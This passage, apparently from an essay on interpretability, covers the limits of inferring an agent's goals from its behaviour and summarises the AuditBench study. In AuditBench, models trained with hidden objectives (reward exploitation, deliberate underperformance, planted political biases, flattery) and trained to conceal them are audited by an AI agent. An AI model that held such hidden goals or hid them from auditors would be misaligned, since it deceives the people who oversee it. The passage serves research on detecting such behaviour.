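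### The same behaviour with different goals

Goals are harder to identify than learning rules. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and always goes left. At least three explanations fit everything it does:

| Reward for left | Reward for right | How the mouse chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It takes the action with the higher reward |
| 0 | 1 | It takes the action with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | It goes left whatever the rewards |

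Watching the mouse for longer won't help, because all three explanations predict that it will always go left. Most people would choose the first, but they would be assuming that mice generally try to get what they find rewarding.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore rewards and simply carry out the observed behaviour.

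When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this preference does not solve the problem. For any explanation made up of a planner and a reward function, reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back gives identical behaviour and adds only a few symbols to the program. So an explanation in which a person wants the opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the sensible one.

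The explanation that ignores rewards may be simpler than the realistic one. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so a program that only generates the behaviour is close to the shortest possible explanation. A realistic explanation of a person must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic explanation longer, though they present this as a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and their results require a language in which steps such as reversing a sign are short.

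These results assume complete knowledge of behaviour and no knowledge of what happens inside the mouse. Looking inside could eliminate some explanations. If researchers found a quantity in its brain for each action, raised the one for "right", and saw the mouse turn right, they could reject a planner that ignores such quantities. They could still describe the quantity as a reward the mouse maximises or, with its sign reversed, as a cost it minimises, because both descriptions predict the same result for every intervention. Choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The choice doesn't affect predictions of what the mouse will do, but it matters to anyone trying to give the mouse what it wants.

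### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers plant something in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were rewarded, and trained it to conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. In the second game, Taylor and colleagues found that observing behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

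Four teams are too few to separate the value of a method from the skill of the people using it, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They trained each version on either example conversations or documents describing its behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

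The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of each investigation, it submitted ten guesses, any of which could count as correct.

| Extra tool | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation | 53.2 |
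| Forcing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6 |
| Reports from a separate automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

The three best tools are behavioural, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs, though they require more freedom than a chat window offers. They also relied on another language model to write varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chatting with the model.

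The agent could also use five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 points.

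In one case, an agent that could only chat with a model found the model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance, asked the model about them, and found the bias in 8 attempts. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, but two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15.

These results don't show that a model's internals contain less information about hidden behaviour than its outputs do. The agent could still chat with the model in every condition, so an extra tool could only reduce its success by distracting it. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent did not realise that the model was writing code to pass particular tests. Sheshadri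 and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap.

The researchers also applied the autoencoders and oracles to only one layer each, using 50 general prompts chosen in advance. Such prompts may reveal little about a behaviour that appears only when someone mentions a particular country. All the behaviours came from brief, deliberate training, which may make them easier to find than behaviours that develop gradually.

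AuditBench compares the practical value of current tools, which is useful to anyone who has to audit a model now. It doesn't measure how much of a network someone must observe to understand it, because it didn't vary the fraction observed.

### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would vary that fraction. Researchers would begin by fixing one thing to explain, such as how a network completes a certain kind of sentence or which outcomes a trained agent pursues. They would reveal a chosen part of the network to an investigator, who would build an explanation and use it to predict the effects of interventions that nobody had yet carried out. Then they would perform the interventions and calculate

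E = Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − baseline)².

The baseline is the best prediction available to someone who has seen only the network's ordinary behaviour. E is 1 if observing the inside did not improve on that baseline, and 0 if the predictions were perfect. Repeating the test with larger samples gives a curve of error against the amount observed.

The shape of the curve depends on how the network spreads out the relevant information. The table gives idealised values of E for a network with 10,000 parts, under a different assumption in each row.

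| What determines the outcome | E with 1% observed | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, of which every part carries a noisy copy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Equal, independent contributions from all parts | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Contributions from pairs, visible only if both parts are | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Whether the number of active parts is odd or even | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One region with 1% of the parts, observed first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

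(In the top row, the noise in each part has ten times the variance of the signal.)

People who think a sample is enough should expect a curve like the one in the top row for well-mixed regions such as motor cortex. Gao and colleagues' sampling bound also implies that the number of parts needed will hardly grow as the network gets larger. Byrnes's theory implies a curve like the one in the bottom row, but only for questions about innate drives and only if the observer starts with the hypothalamus and brainstem. A random sample of the same size should do badly. On questions about what an animal has learned to want, the error should stay high until the observer also sees the cortex.

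Those who doubt that partial observation is enough should expect a slow decline, as in the second and third rows. Lillicrap and Kording's argument suggests such a curve for any broad ability, since each part may store different facts. These doubters would also expect investigators who have the training recipe to make fewer errors about how a network learns, before anyone has looked inside it. Researchers could test this by giving the recipe to half of the investigators.

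Several mistakes could produce a misleading curve, and the most tempting is to choose the sample after seeing the whole. Suppose an experimenter measures 10,000 units over 50 trials, none of them related to the outcome. The strongest correlation between a unit and the outcome will still be about 0.5 by chance, and someone shown only that unit would think that observing one unit in 10,000 had been enough. Even if the chosen part really matters, as a super weight does, the observations needed to find it should be counted on the horizontal axis. In a fair test, the experimenter would choose the sample by a rule fixed in advance, or choose it in one network and score it in another trained from a different seed.

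If the effects of the test interventions are easy to predict, even poor explanations would look good. Jamming a transistor made no difference in nearly half of Jonas and Kording's trials on a microprocessor, so always predicting "no change" would often have been right. The tests should therefore include many interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. For the mouse that always goes left, changing the internal quantity attached to "right" is more informative than watching more left turns.

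Investigators also use knowledge from outside the system they are observing. Nayebi and colleagues' classifiers needed only a few hundred numbers about each layer they classified, but they had been trained on many networks whose learning rules were known. To imitate the study of a brain, researchers would have to leave an entire type of learning rule or goal out of the training data and allow "none of these" as an answer.

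A high error is harder to interpret than a low one. Accurate predictions from 1 per cent of a network show that 1 per cent was enough for those predictions. But if an investigator fails with 50 per cent, the information might be missing or the method might be poor, as with AuditBench's agent. Researchers would need to try several methods on every sample and plot the best result. Even that would show only how much observation is enough with the methods available.

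Researchers could start with the network that adds modulo 23 and move on to language models with planted goals. Repeating the experiment on networks of several sizes would show whether the number of parts that must be observed stays at a few hundred or grows with the network. A brain has noise, unknown synaptic strengths and chemical signals that these networks lack, so researchers would also have to degrade the measurements to match real brain recordings. Even then, applying the results to a human brain would assume that brains spread information across their parts in the same way as the networks tested.
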